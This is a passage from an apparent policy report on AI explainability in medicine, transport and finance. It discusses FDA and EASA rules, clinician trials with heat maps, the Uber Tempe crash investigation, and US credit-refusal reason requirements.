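|---|---|---|---|
| No images or signals | Meets it | Fails | Meets it if the model reads only suitable text and test results |
| Uses medical information | Meets it | Fails | Meets it if the sources are well understood and accepted |
| Supports a professional's judgement | Meets it | Fails if it gives a specific diagnosis | Meets it with a list of options |
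| Independent review | Meets it with the rule and its source | Can't rescue the model | Depends on what the doctor can check |

### Evidence for the doctor, mechanism for the developer

The kidney patient's doctor needs to know whether the guideline supports the treatment. If the model keeps recommending home dialysis to people who live alone and can't manage it, the developer needs to find out why, though the answer wouldn't help the doctor decide what to do that day. The software might be retrieving the wrong passages, or the network might be misreading the right ones. To check, the developer can give the network the correct passage by hand and run the case again. If the recommendation is still wrong, the fault is probably in the network or its instructions, and studying the network's internal features might help to find it.

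The FDA's test does consider mechanism in one of its other examples, where a model trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinics suggests what to do after a mammogram. The model fails the test partly because the doctor can't tell which variables most influenced the suggestion. A developer could use SHAP or a similar method to provide a list of variables. The usability tests that the FDA sometimes recommends would show whether doctors understood the list, but not whether it was faithful to the model.

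Medical device regulators define explainability broadly enough to cover both the evidence behind a model's output and the mechanism that produced it. In June 2024, the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, published joint principles in the FDA's *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*. The principles define "logic" as information about how a model reached an output, or about the basis for a decision. Explainability is the degree to which someone can explain that logic in a way a person can understand.

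Under the principles, sharing the logic is valuable when it is available and easily understood. The manufacturer of an opaque network can therefore follow them without explaining any of its outputs. It would still be good practice to describe the network's performance, its known failures and any patient groups poorly represented in the data. A hospital may find this information more useful than a heat map, because it helps the hospital judge whether the network will work for its own patients.

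The principles also include patients among the people who need information. Under US law, the FDA treats software that advises patients directly as a device, so a program that tells a diabetic how much insulin to inject is subject to regulation even if it explains how it calculated the dose.

A company that builds medical software on another company's language model may know little about that model. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. Lenz (2026) stresses in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), one proposal would let the developer of the underlying model send confidential information directly to the FDA. The regulator would then know things about the model that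 neither the doctor nor the device's manufacturer did.

The paper also acknowledges that such devices may have too many possible inputs and outputs to test. According to MedTech Dive, the FDA is considering assessing the devices' competence through exams, supervision and public reporting, an approach inspired by how physicians are evaluated. It would depend more on how a device performs than on an explanation of how it works.

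### Model information in health records

Many hospitals get predictive models as part of their electronic record software. A 2024 rule, HTI-1, required developers who supplied such models with certified software to tell users such things as what data the models were trained on and how well they performed. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that this would help users judge whether a model was fair, valid, effective and safe. When the US health department finalised the rule, certified software supported care at more than 96% of hospitals, according to Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule*.

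The government has now abolished these "model card" requirements. ONC, the health department office that oversees certification, set out the new rule, HTI-5, in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026). The rule came out on 28 October 2026 and takes effect on 28 December, except for some provisions that take effect on 1 January 2027. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that the rule also removes the duty to manage the risks of predictive models. ONC had proposed dropping 34 of its 60 certification criteria and dropped only 14, but it went ahead with this change.

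ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's preference for deregulating AI when it proposed the change, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. Developers had been subject to the requirements for only about a year by then, which is a short time to show that patients benefited.

An earlier failure shows why hospitals want such information and why it isn't enough. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong and colleagues tested a model from Epic, a large supplier of medical record software, on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. The developer had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers measured 0.63. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays and still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. About one in eight of its alerts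 were right (843 of 6,971). A hospital reading a model card might have asked how similar its patients were to the developer's, but the card would presumably have quoted the developer's better figures.

Developers may still have duties under their contracts, FDA rules and anti-discrimination law, as National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* points out. A hospital that wants the old information from its supplier should therefore ask for it in the contract.

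### Heat maps and radiologists' outlines

Doctors often use saliency maps to check whether a model relied on the right part of an image. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), Saporta and colleagues compared maps from seven methods with outlines that radiologists drew around ten kinds of abnormality. They also asked other radiologists to mark the same images to measure how well radiologists agree with each other.

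One of their measures divides the area that the map and the outline share by the total area they cover:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap R|}{|M \cup R|}$$

where *M* is the highlighted region and *R* is the radiologist's outline. If the outline of a small nodule covers 100 pixels and the map highlights 400 pixels that include all of it, the score is 0.25. A second measure is more forgiving and counts a success whenever the map's strongest point falls inside the outline.

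All seven methods did significantly worse than the radiologists. Grad-CAM, which builds its map from the later layers of a network, was generally the best, but it fell furthest behind the radiologists on small abnormalities and those with complicated shapes. Its maps were more accurate when the model's confidence was higher. Doctors are therefore likely to get the worst maps for some of the cases where they most need help, such as a small nodule for which the model's confidence is low.

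A map can be faithful to the network and still score low. If a network relied on a hospital's marker in the corner of the X-ray, a faithful map would highlight the marker and score zero. The experiment shows that doctors can't rely on these maps to outline disease, but it doesn't show whether the network or the map causes the low scores.

### Whether explanations protect doctors from a bad model

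Jabbour and colleagues tested this directly in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (*JAMA*, 2023). They gave 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray. The participants judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was responsible.

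The participants first diagnosed two patients without help. They then saw six cases with predictions from an AI model, three from a standard version and three from a version that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for example, predicted pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see heat maps with the predictions, while the other 231 saw the predictions alone. With the biased models, the maps highlighted features unrelated to the disease, such as low bone density, so an attentive doctor could have noticed the bias.

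| What participants saw | Change in accuracy from 73.0% without help | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | 0.5 to 5.2 |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 points | 2.0 to 6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 points | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The heat maps reversed only about 2.3 points of the harm, a difference that could easily be due to chance (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2 points). Even at the top of that range, they would have reversed less than two thirds of it. The trial used written cases and one style of explanation, so it doesn't show that every kind of explanation would fail on a real ward. But it does undermine the idea that doctors who can see which areas a model relied on will usually recognise a faulty model.

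Other explanations have increased trust without making it more selective. In *Care to Explain?* (2024), Prinster and colleagues gave 220 physicians chest X-rays with AI advice. Some saw the important region highlighted, and others saw similar images from earlier cases. When the advice was right, 92.8% of diagnoses were correct with highlighting and 85.3% with similar images. When it was wrong, 23.6% were correct with highlighting and 26.1% with similar images. Taken at face value, these differences of 7.5 and 2.5 points mean that highlighting would give better average accuracy unless the model was wrong more than three quarters of the time. But most physicians who received wrong advice made the wrong diagnosis with either explanation.

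#### Trials with language models

Written explanations from language models worked better in at least one experiment. For *The Effect of Medical Explanations from Large Language Models*, Spitzer and colleagues (2025) collected 2,020 assessments of patient cases from radiologists. Some worked without AI, and others received a diagnosis alone, a comparison of several possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2% compared with no AI and by 7.2% compared with the diagnosis alone. The researchers think the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the model's mistakes.

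If so, the reasoning could be useful without being faithful. A radiologist can check a statement such as "the lesion has a smooth border" against the image, whether or not it influenced the model, while a heat map contains no statement to check. This partly supports the FDA's emphasis on evidence that a professional can review. The same text would be a poor guide for a developer trying to fix the model, because the model may have reached its diagnosis for other reasons.

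Fluent text can mislead even doctors who know its limits. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning*, studied 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI. Half received sound advice from ChatGPT on six cases. The other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six. Their diagnostic accuracy was 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the first group. The trial was small and didn't compare advice with and without reasons, but it suggests that training doctors to be sceptical won't fully protect them.

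### Ghassemi's case for validation

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainability in artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue that explanations of single cases can't do what doctors want from them. A heat map may highlight the right part of a lung without revealing what the model detected there. The doctor has to guess, and will tend to assume that the model detected what she would have looked for. The explanation may also be wrong, so a doctor who was unsure about the prediction must now judge the explanation too. Ghassemi and colleagues conclude that hospitals should rely on thorough validation, including tests on patients from other places. They still consider explanations useful to developers and auditors who look for faults across many cases.

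A test on local patients revealed that the sepsis model missed two thirds of cases. Explanations of its alerts couldn't have revealed this, because the model raised no alerts for the patients it missed.

The MASAI trial in Sweden shows what good validation can achieve. Kristina Lång and colleagues randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to have their mammograms read either in the usual way by two radiologists or with the help of AI. In results published in 2025, screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group. In 2026 the researchers reported that 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group developed cancer between screenings, a sign that screening missed something, compared with 1.76 in the other group. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial met its goal of showing that AI was not worse. The software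 also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, but the trial tested the whole system, so it can't show whether the marks helped.

One reply to Ghassemi and colleagues is that their criticism doesn't apply to scorecards and other intrinsically interpretable models. Another is that validation also has gaps, since testing on similar patients wouldn't have exposed the asthma pattern in the pneumonia records. A third, from defenders of post hoc explanations, is that even approximate explanations may improve the decisions doctors make with software. The experiment with radiologists and step-by-step reasoning gives this third reply some support, but the trial with biased models is evidence against it for heat maps.

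Validating a model without its users can also lead regulators to badly overestimate its value to patients. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean and colleagues tested language models on ten medical scenarios. On their own, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. When 1,298 members of the public worked through the scenarios, those using the same models identified one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than those using their usual sources. People using the models often left out important details or failed to pick out the right suggestion.

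Ghassemi and colleagues are therefore right to put evidence of performance ahead of explanations when a model is opaque. A hospital should first seek evidence of how well its own staff and patients do with the system. An explanation is worth adding when the reader can check it against the patient or the published evidence. Developers should keep studying how their models work internally, whether or not doctors are shown explanations.

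### A possible blood test for Alzheimer's disease

Researchers also use interpretability to learn biology from models that have found patterns people missed. In *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (2026), the interpretability company Goodfire describes work on Pleiades, a model built by the biotechnology company Prima Mente. Pleiades analyses DNA fragments in the blood, and its output can help distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from those without it.

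The researchers found that the model relied heavily on the length of the fragments, which scientists had studied in cancer but had not established as a sign of Alzheimer's. They then built a much simpler classifier that used fragment lengths directly. If the model had found a real signal, this classifier should work on its own. The companies reported that it also worked on a separate group of patients.

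That is a stronger test than labelling an internal feature and finding the label plausible. But the team that made the discovery also ran the check, and no outside laboratory appears to have confirmed it yet. DNA fragment length can also depend on how a clinic stores and processes blood samples. If samples from patients and healthy people were handled differently, length could be a shortcut, much like the marker on an X-ray. An independent laboratory could settle this by collecting new samples from both groups in the same way and measuring the fragments without knowing who has the disease.

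## Transport: certification, the driver or pilot, and accident investigation

A driver or pilot may have only seconds to check an AI recommendation, whereas a doctor can often take a few minutes. Most of the effort to understand AI systems in transport therefore comes before they are used, when engineers and regulators decide whether they are safe, or after a crash, when investigators work out the cause.

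### From requirement to code and tests

Regulators accept the DO-178C standard as a way to show that aircraft software is safe. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, explains that for the most critical software, engineers must trace every requirement forward to code and tests, and every piece of code back to a requirement. Code that no requirement calls for counts as a fault even if it works correctly.

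Suppose a warning must sound whenever an aircraft is below 500 feet with its wheels up. One line of code checks both conditions, and three tests cover it.

| Below 500 feet | Wheels up | Warning sounds |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | No |
| Yes | No | No |

The first two tests differ only in the height, and the first and third differ only in the wheels, so the tests show that each condition affects the warning by itself. Engineers also record which parts of the code ran during testing. If somebody had left in a line that silences the warning during an engine fire, the record would show that no test had run it. The engineers would look for the requirement behind the line, find none and remove it.

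If a neural network has to find the runway in camera images from three miles away in daylight, engineers can test whether it does, but they can't point to the weights that implement the requirement. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (2025), add that the record of which code ran becomes useless. Every neuron takes part in every calculation, so a single image is enough to reach 100% coverage. If the network has also learned to treat a straight, well-lit road as a runway, no untested line of code would reveal it.

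Non-determinism, where the same input can produce different outputs, is a poor explanation of the problem for aircraft, although Zietsman largely attributes the problem to it. Regulators are starting with models that stay fixed after training, and Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for the manufacturers Leonardo, Airbus and Collins, point out that a trained model's outputs are not random. The small loan network was also hard to read, even though it involved no randomness.

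European regulators want to fill the gap with what they call learning assurance, which extends the tracing to data and training. The developer of the runway network would record where the images came from, who checked the labels and which training run produced the final version. It would then test that version on separate images and show that it behaved the same way on the aircraft's smaller computer. These records could help an engineer discover that nearly all the training images showed dry runways, but they don't explain why the network marked a particular road.

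### What aviation regulators ask for

A March 2024 concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines AI explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how a system produces its results, with the right level of detail and at the right time. The definition is unusual in mentioning time.

EASA then divides explainability in two. Developers, certifiers and accident investigators need a very detailed account of how the system works inside. Pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers need explanations that suit the task they are doing, which EASA calls operational explainability. How much they need depends on how they share the work with the system:

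- A display that highlights other aircraft more clearly needs no explanations beyond what existing cockpit rules require.
- An assistant that recommends a diversion airport has to explain itself well enough for the pilot to judge the recommendation.
- A fully autonomous flight needs no operational explanations because it has no operator, though developers and investigators would still need theirs.

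EASA's concept paper is weak on faithfulness. One objective is that the applicant should ensure that each explanation is valid, but EASA suggests no way to do this. The methods it lists for explaining image networks include saliency maps, some of which barely change when researchers randomize the network's weights.

EASA acknowledges that engineers may not always be able to see how a network produces its outputs, and that other safety measures may have to cover the remaining risk. To compensate, it limits what the networks may do. Aviation software is graded from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it would have no effect on safety. EASA will initially not accept machine learning at levels A or B.

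The European rules are still proposals. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act, which leaves aircraft largely to aviation law. A second proposal is to connect these specifications to the existing aviation rules, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. In June 2026 EASA (2026) released a draft third edition of its concept paper, extending it to advanced automation and to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Comments closed on 12 August. In a paper for a regulators' conference in September, EASA (2026) said the explanation a system must give should be "fit for the safety and operational context", so the amount of explanation required still depends on the case.

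The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started from individual projects, and its 2024 roadmap doesn't yet contain detailed certification rules. As Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise it, applicants will have to show that people can understand or oversee an AI system's decisions. Oversight doesn't require understanding, since a pilot can oversee a system by watching what it does without knowing why.

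One of the FAA's first cases was a Collins network that recommends a cruising altitude. It is a level D function, so a failure would have only minor effects, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. The company and the FAA agreed on evidence about the network's design, training data, intended operating conditions and test results. The network replaces a slower conventional algorithm, which engineers can presumably use as a reference at any point they choose. A network that recognises runways has no such reference, so this approval may not be much of a guide to harder cases.

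#### The joint standard

A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe is writing a shared standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. Slides from August 2025 gave a publication target of June 2026 (SAE International & EUROCAE, 2025), but EUROCAE's *WG 114* page now lists the document as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. The first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for anything more critical.

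The FAA worries that the draft focuses on how developers build a model rather than on evaluating the finished one. The agency wants applicants to set and meet requirements for properties such as the model's expected error, its confidence and how much its output changes when the input changes slightly. An engineer can measure all of these without looking inside the network.

The FAA is right that a careful process can still produce a network that has learned unwanted behavior. But tests of the finished network can't demonstrate failure rates as low as aviation requires for its most critical equipment, as the earlier calculation for failure-free testing showed. For level A, regulators would need evidence from both the development process and testing, and probably something more, such as a conventional system that checks the network's output. That may be why nobody has agreed on how to approve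 a level A network.

### Standards for road vehicles

Carmakers also trace requirements, under the vehicle electronics standard ISO 26262, and have the same trouble doing so for neural networks. ISO's main guidance on AI safety in road vehicles is ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024. It advises developers to derive safety requirements for the AI component, check that the data suit those requirements, and argue, with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. Explainability is one of several properties that can support this argument, but a developer could rely mostly on others, such as robustness.

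The document is voluntary and provisional. "PAS" stands for publicly available specification, which ISO publishes when an industry wants guidance before a full standard is ready.

UN Regulation 157, which is binding in the countries that apply it, covers cars that keep their lane on motorways without the driver's constant attention. It specifies what the car must do, how it must hand control back to the driver and what it must record. A manufacturer can meet these requirements without explaining the outputs of any neural network.

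In January 2026 a UN working party approved a draft regulation for automated driving systems in general and sent it to its parent body for a vote in June. The draft relies on a safety case (an organised argument that the system is safe enough), audits, tests and monitoring after sale. UN regulations normally take effect at least six months after adoption, so this one can't bind manufacturers before 2027. A manufacturer could use interpretability results in its safety case, but an auditor might accept a case without them.

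American carmakers certify their own vehicles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) mostly intervenes when it suspects a defect in vehicles already on the road. Investigators in the United States therefore have to do more of the work of understanding a driving system.

### What a driver or pilot can absorb in seconds

At 110 km/h a car travels about 31 metres every second. People speak at about 150 words a minute, so a spoken "Take over" lasts 0.8 seconds, during which the car covers 24 metres. Adding a reason, as in "Take over, the lane markings ahead no longer match the map because of roadworks", lengthens the warning to 5.6 seconds and the distance to about 170 metres.

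The driver also needs time to react. In 2019 Bo Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies of drivers taking over from automation and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds, with averages in single studies or conditions ranging from under one second to almost 20. A driver who listened to all of the long message and then took the average time to react would travel more than 250 metres before acting, compared with a little over 100 metres for the short message.

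Under UN Regulation 157, if the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car must normally wait at least 10 seconds before it starts bringing itself to a stop. That is long enough to give the driver a sentence of explanation. When a collision is imminent, the car has to act by itself because no message will be fast enough.

A crash that killed three people in China in March 2025 shows that a warning can give a reason and still come too late. A Xiaomi SU7 was travelling at 116 km/h on an expressway with driver assistance on when it reached a section closed for roadworks. According to Xiaomi's published timeline, the car warned of an obstacle ahead and began to slow down. The driver took over one second later, and the car hit a concrete barrier between one and three seconds after that.

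EASA's concept paper calls for concise explanations in urgent situations. Where time is critical, it says there is no benefit in explaining in real time, and the explanation can come afterwards or when the pilot asks for it.

Airliners already have a collision-avoidance system that directs pilots to climb or descend without explaining why. Pilots should begin to respond within about five seconds. They follow the instruction because they learned in training what the system does and when to obey it. EASA calls this knowledge "latent explainability" because pilots draw on it during the flight to make sense of what the system is doing. The system uses conventional software, but the same arrangement would suit a neural network.

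#### Warnings of reduced confidence

A warning that the system is becoming less reliable can be more useful to a driver than an explanation of the system's behavior, because the warning can come before anything goes wrong. It also makes clear that the driver should pay attention. A driver who learns that the network misclassified a shadow as a lane marking still has to work out whether that matters.

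Tove Helldin and colleagues tested such a display in 2013 with 59 Swedish drivers in a simulator. The simulated car drove itself through snow, and one group saw a continuous indication of how well it could drive in those conditions. These drivers took control faster when they needed to, even though they spent more time looking away from the road. They also trusted the car less, which was probably an improvement, since the snow really was limiting its ability to drive.

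Explanations had less effect in a driving simulator experiment that Moritz Körber and colleagues published in 2018. The 40 participants received several requests to take over from the car, and some of them were told the reason for each request afterwards. Those participants felt they understood the system better, but they didn't trust it more. An explanation given after a takeover also can't help the driver carry it out.

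Very short explanations can help drivers while the car is acting. In 2015 Jeamin Koo and colleagues studied 64 drivers in a simulated car that could brake automatically. Drivers who heard only what the car was doing ("Car is braking") performed poorly. Those who heard only why ("Obstacle ahead") did better and preferred their message. Drivers who heard both drove most safely but had more negative feelings. The "Obstacle ahead" message described the road rather than how the software worked, so drivers could check it by looking through the windscreen.

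These were simulator studies, and Helldin's display shows only that people can use reliability information if it is accurate. A real network may be highly confident and wrong. EASA therefore wants the system to estimate its confidence in each output, monitor whether its inputs are still within the conditions it was designed for, and warn the user about unsafe conditions early enough to act. For the runway network, a separate sensor could measure visibility and switch the network off in fog, whatever its confidence score.

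Fuller reasons are worth giving when a pilot has several minutes. A system that recommends a diversion airport could show the fuel remaining, the forecast and the forecast's source. EASA stresses the source because two pilots may otherwise rely on different weather reports without realising it. The pilot can check this information without knowing how the network combined it, as with a doctor reading a guideline.

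### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety operator sat behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious accidents in the United States, used the car's logs to reconstruct the seconds before the crash.

| Seconds before impact | The system's classification | What it predicted or did |
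|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | First detected her by radar, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Treated her as stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Treated her as stationary |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Alternated between vehicle and unknown object | Alternated between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Treated her as stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Predicted that she would continue along the next lane |
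| 1.5 | Unknown object | Placed her partly in the car's path and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Placed her fully in the car's path, with no room left to steer; suppressed braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded a warning and began to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | | The operator took the steering wheel |

The changing labels were dangerous because the software was designed to stop using an object's earlier positions to predict its path whenever its classification changed. Herzberg was walking steadily towards the car's lane, but the system repeatedly treated her as a new object. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

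There had been enough time to stop. The car was travelling at about 44 mph. Braking hard, at 7 metres per second squared, it would have needed roughly

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{(19.8)^2}{2 \times 7} \approx 28 \text{ metres}$$

plus a little for the brakes to respond. When the system first classified her as a bicycle, it was still about 50 metres away.

Uber's engineers had added the one-second suppression because they worried that false alarms would cause unnecessary emergency braking. During that second, the software was supposed to verify the hazard or the operator was supposed to take over. Volvo, which made the car, had fitted its own automatic braking, but Uber's system disabled it while it was driving the car.

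The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road while she looked at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures and poor supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. Even a perfect explanation of the software would not have covered these human and management failures.

The investigators reached these conclusions without having to interpret a neural network to find out which pixels or laser reflections made the system switch from "vehicle" to "bicycle". The log recorded each classification, and engineers could read the ordinary code that determined how the system used those classifications. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and removed the one-second delay. Both repairs would help even if the classifier still made the same mistakes.

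The log was this informative because Uber's test car saved the output of each stage. UN Regulation 157 requires a much simpler record for automated lane keeping, mainly of events such as switching the system on, asking the driver to take over, starting an emergency manoeuvre and detecting a collision. Such a record would have helped investigators establish who was in control in Tempe, but it would not have shown that the software repeatedly discarded Herzberg's earlier positions.

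### Crashes without named intermediate steps

In the Tempe car, separate parts of the software detected objects, predicted their movement and planned the route. In an end-to-end driving system, a single large network learns to turn camera images into a path or into steering and braking. The network may not have to classify an object as a bicycle, for example, before it determines whether to brake. Tesla said in its release notes for version 12 of Full Self-Driving that such a network had replaced more than 300,000 lines of handwritten code for city streets.

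In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by Teslas using this software, which a driver is supposed to supervise. The investigation covered about 2.9 million cars. The agency had 58 reports, including six of cars that entered an intersection on a red light and then crashed. Some drivers complained that the car hadn't displayed the traffic light correctly or hadn't warned them what it was about to do.

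Investigators can learn a lot without interpreting the network. Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested that something about the intersection was causing them. NHTSA reported that Tesla had since acted to address the problem there. The pattern of failures was enough to find a dangerous location and to check later whether the failures stopped. It doesn't show whether the network confused two signals, copied the car in front or had learned to go at that point in the road, so it gives little assurance about other intersections with the same feature.

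The picture on the driver's screen is weaker evidence than the Tempe log. In Tempe, the planning software had to use the classification it received, so the log showed what it was working from. In an end-to-end network, one branch may draw the screen while another chooses the path, and the second may use information that never appears on the screen. If the screen showed a green light when the real one was red, the system probably misread the signal. But if the screen correctly showed red and the car went anyway, the investigator would know only that the display and the driving did not match.

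An investigator could learn more by replaying the event through the car's neural network. The car would need to save only its inputs, the exact software version and whatever the network held in memory when the recording began. It wouldn't need to save every neuron's activity, because a fixed network with no random step repeats its calculation exactly. Eight cameras each taking 30 one-megapixel images a second produce about 240 megabytes a second at one byte per pixel. The last 30 seconds would take up about 7 gigabytes before compression, which fits on a cheap memory card.

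With this recording, the investigator could remove a green arrow for the neighbouring lane from the images and run the network again. If the car now stops, and removing other objects of the same size makes no difference, the arrow probably caused it to go. The investigator could repeat the edit on images of other intersections to see how widespread the problem is. This test has the same weaknesses as the earlier tests on edited X-rays.

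EASA's plans for aircraft come close to making such a replay possible. Its concept paper calls for a recording from which investigators can accurately reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs and the crew's interactions with the system. It also calls for memory that survives a crash and tools to read the data. If regulators required the same for end-to-end cars, plus a record of the exact model version, investigators could again establish many causes from logs. They would also need to experiment on the network, and would depend on the manufacturer for access to it.

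### Driving models that state their reasons

Some developers train driving models to generate explanations of their actions. A car might output "Slowing down because a cyclist is moving into the lane" as it brakes. The explanation would help an investigator if it were the missing intermediate step in the car's decision, but it may only look like one.

The way developers obtain the reasons raises doubts. For an influential 2018 dataset, Jinkyu Kim and colleagues collected nearly 7,000 driving videos with descriptions of what the driver did and why. The annotators had watched the videos but hadn't driven the cars, so a model trained on their descriptions learns which reasons an onlooker would find plausible. Kim and colleagues recognised this problem and tried to tie the descriptions to the image regions that their driving model attended to, but attention is only weak evidence of what caused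 an action.

Newer models write the reason before they choose a path, so the reason could influence the driving. In 2025 Nvidia reported that its Alpamayo-R1 model planned up to 12% more accurately in difficult situations than a version that produced only a path. Further training increased the agreement between its stated reasons and its actions by 37%. These results suggest that learning to reason in words can make a model drive better. They don't show that a particular sentence caused a particular manoeuvre, because the network could have selected braking before it wrote anything.

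Xurui Song and colleagues tested this more directly in 2025. They trained models to write their reasoning and then plan a route, and compared the results when they removed different kinds of information. Planning scores changed only slightly without the written reasoning, but fell a lot without information about the car's motion and its navigation instructions. Song and colleagues suggest that the reasoning is mostly a by-product of training.

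Their result may not apply to every model or situation. In ordinary driving, a car's recent motion is a very good guide to the next few seconds, so words add little. They could matter more in unusual events, such as a mattress falling off a lorry. Investigators would most want to rely on the stated reason in such cases, but average scores reveal little about them.

A manufacturer that wants people to believe the sentences could test them in the way that researchers test chains of thought. Suppose the model writes "Braking for the cyclist" and brakes. Engineers could make three changes, one at a time:

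1. Replace the sentence with "Keeping speed, the lane is clear" and leave the images alone. If the car still brakes, the sentence wasn't needed for the braking.
2. Remove the cyclist from the images but keep the original sentence. If the car still brakes, either the words or something else in the scene is enough to cause it.
3. Remove the cyclist and let the model write a new sentence. If it brakes and now gives a different reason, such as a parked van, the original reason was at best incomplete.

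A car that passes the first test by continuing to brake may well be the safer one, because a wrong word in its explanation can't make it hit a cyclist. But the explanation would be a poor record of why the car braked. An investigator would treat it as a lead to check against the saved images, like a driver's sincere but possibly mistaken account of the crash.

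## Finance: credit decisions, model validation and supervision

A crash investigator can check a car's stated reason against the saved images, but a rejected loan applicant usually has only the bank's letter and can't rerun the model with different inputs. The applicant has to rely on the law and the bank's supervisors to make sure that the letter is true.

The bank's validators, who check its models independently, have the model, the data and weeks to study both. They need to know whether the model will predict defaults well across the whole loan book, including in a recession unlike anything in the training data. A bank can give refused applicants accurate reasons even when its model is about to cause large losses, and it may have no reasons they can use even when the model is excellent.

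### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending. Regulation B, which implements it, requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant specific principal reasons, or tell her that she may ask for them, within 30 days of receiving a complete application. A letter stating only that the applicant missed the qualifying score isn't enough, according to the rule's text in *Reg B Adverse Action* on BankersOnline, a forum for compliance staff.

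The official commentary to Regulation B, which the Federal Reserve reproduces, requires the reasons a lender gives to accurately describe factors it actually scored and to include every principal reason. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must disclose it, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but states that more than four are unlikely to help.

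These rules do more to ensure that the reasons are faithful than that they are useful. They also cover decisions that people and models share. If a model rejects an applicant, the reasons must come from the model. If the applicant's score falls in a middle range that doesn't settle the decision and a loan officer then rejects her, the refusal letter must draw on both the score and the officer's review.

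The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, told lenders in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) and a second circular in 2023 that using a black-box model doesn't excuse them from giving specific reasons. It also told them that they can't just tick items on the sample checklist if those items don't explain the decision. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that the bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025. It described the withdrawal of this and other guidance as "not necessarily final", according to America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, but it won't enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime.

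The duty to give reasons remains because it comes from the Act and the regulation, not from the circulars. Much of the 2023 circular's content also remains in older commentary. The copy on CustomsMobile, which the site last checked for updates in August 2026, still states that ticking the closest reason on the form doesn't satisfy the rule. For example, a lender that looks only at bank references has to write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". There is no longer an explicit official statement that a lender's failure to understand its own model is no defence. But the regulation contains no exception for complex models, so a lender who tried that defence would still have a weak case.

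An applicant's own letter may now matter more for detecting discrimination. The Legal 500's *CFPB Releases Annual Fair Lending Report For 2025* (2026) reports that the CFPB has removed the "effects test" from Regulation B. Under that test, a neutral-looking policy could be unlawful if it disproportionately harmed a protected group. The bureau has also closed the investigations that relied on this approach.

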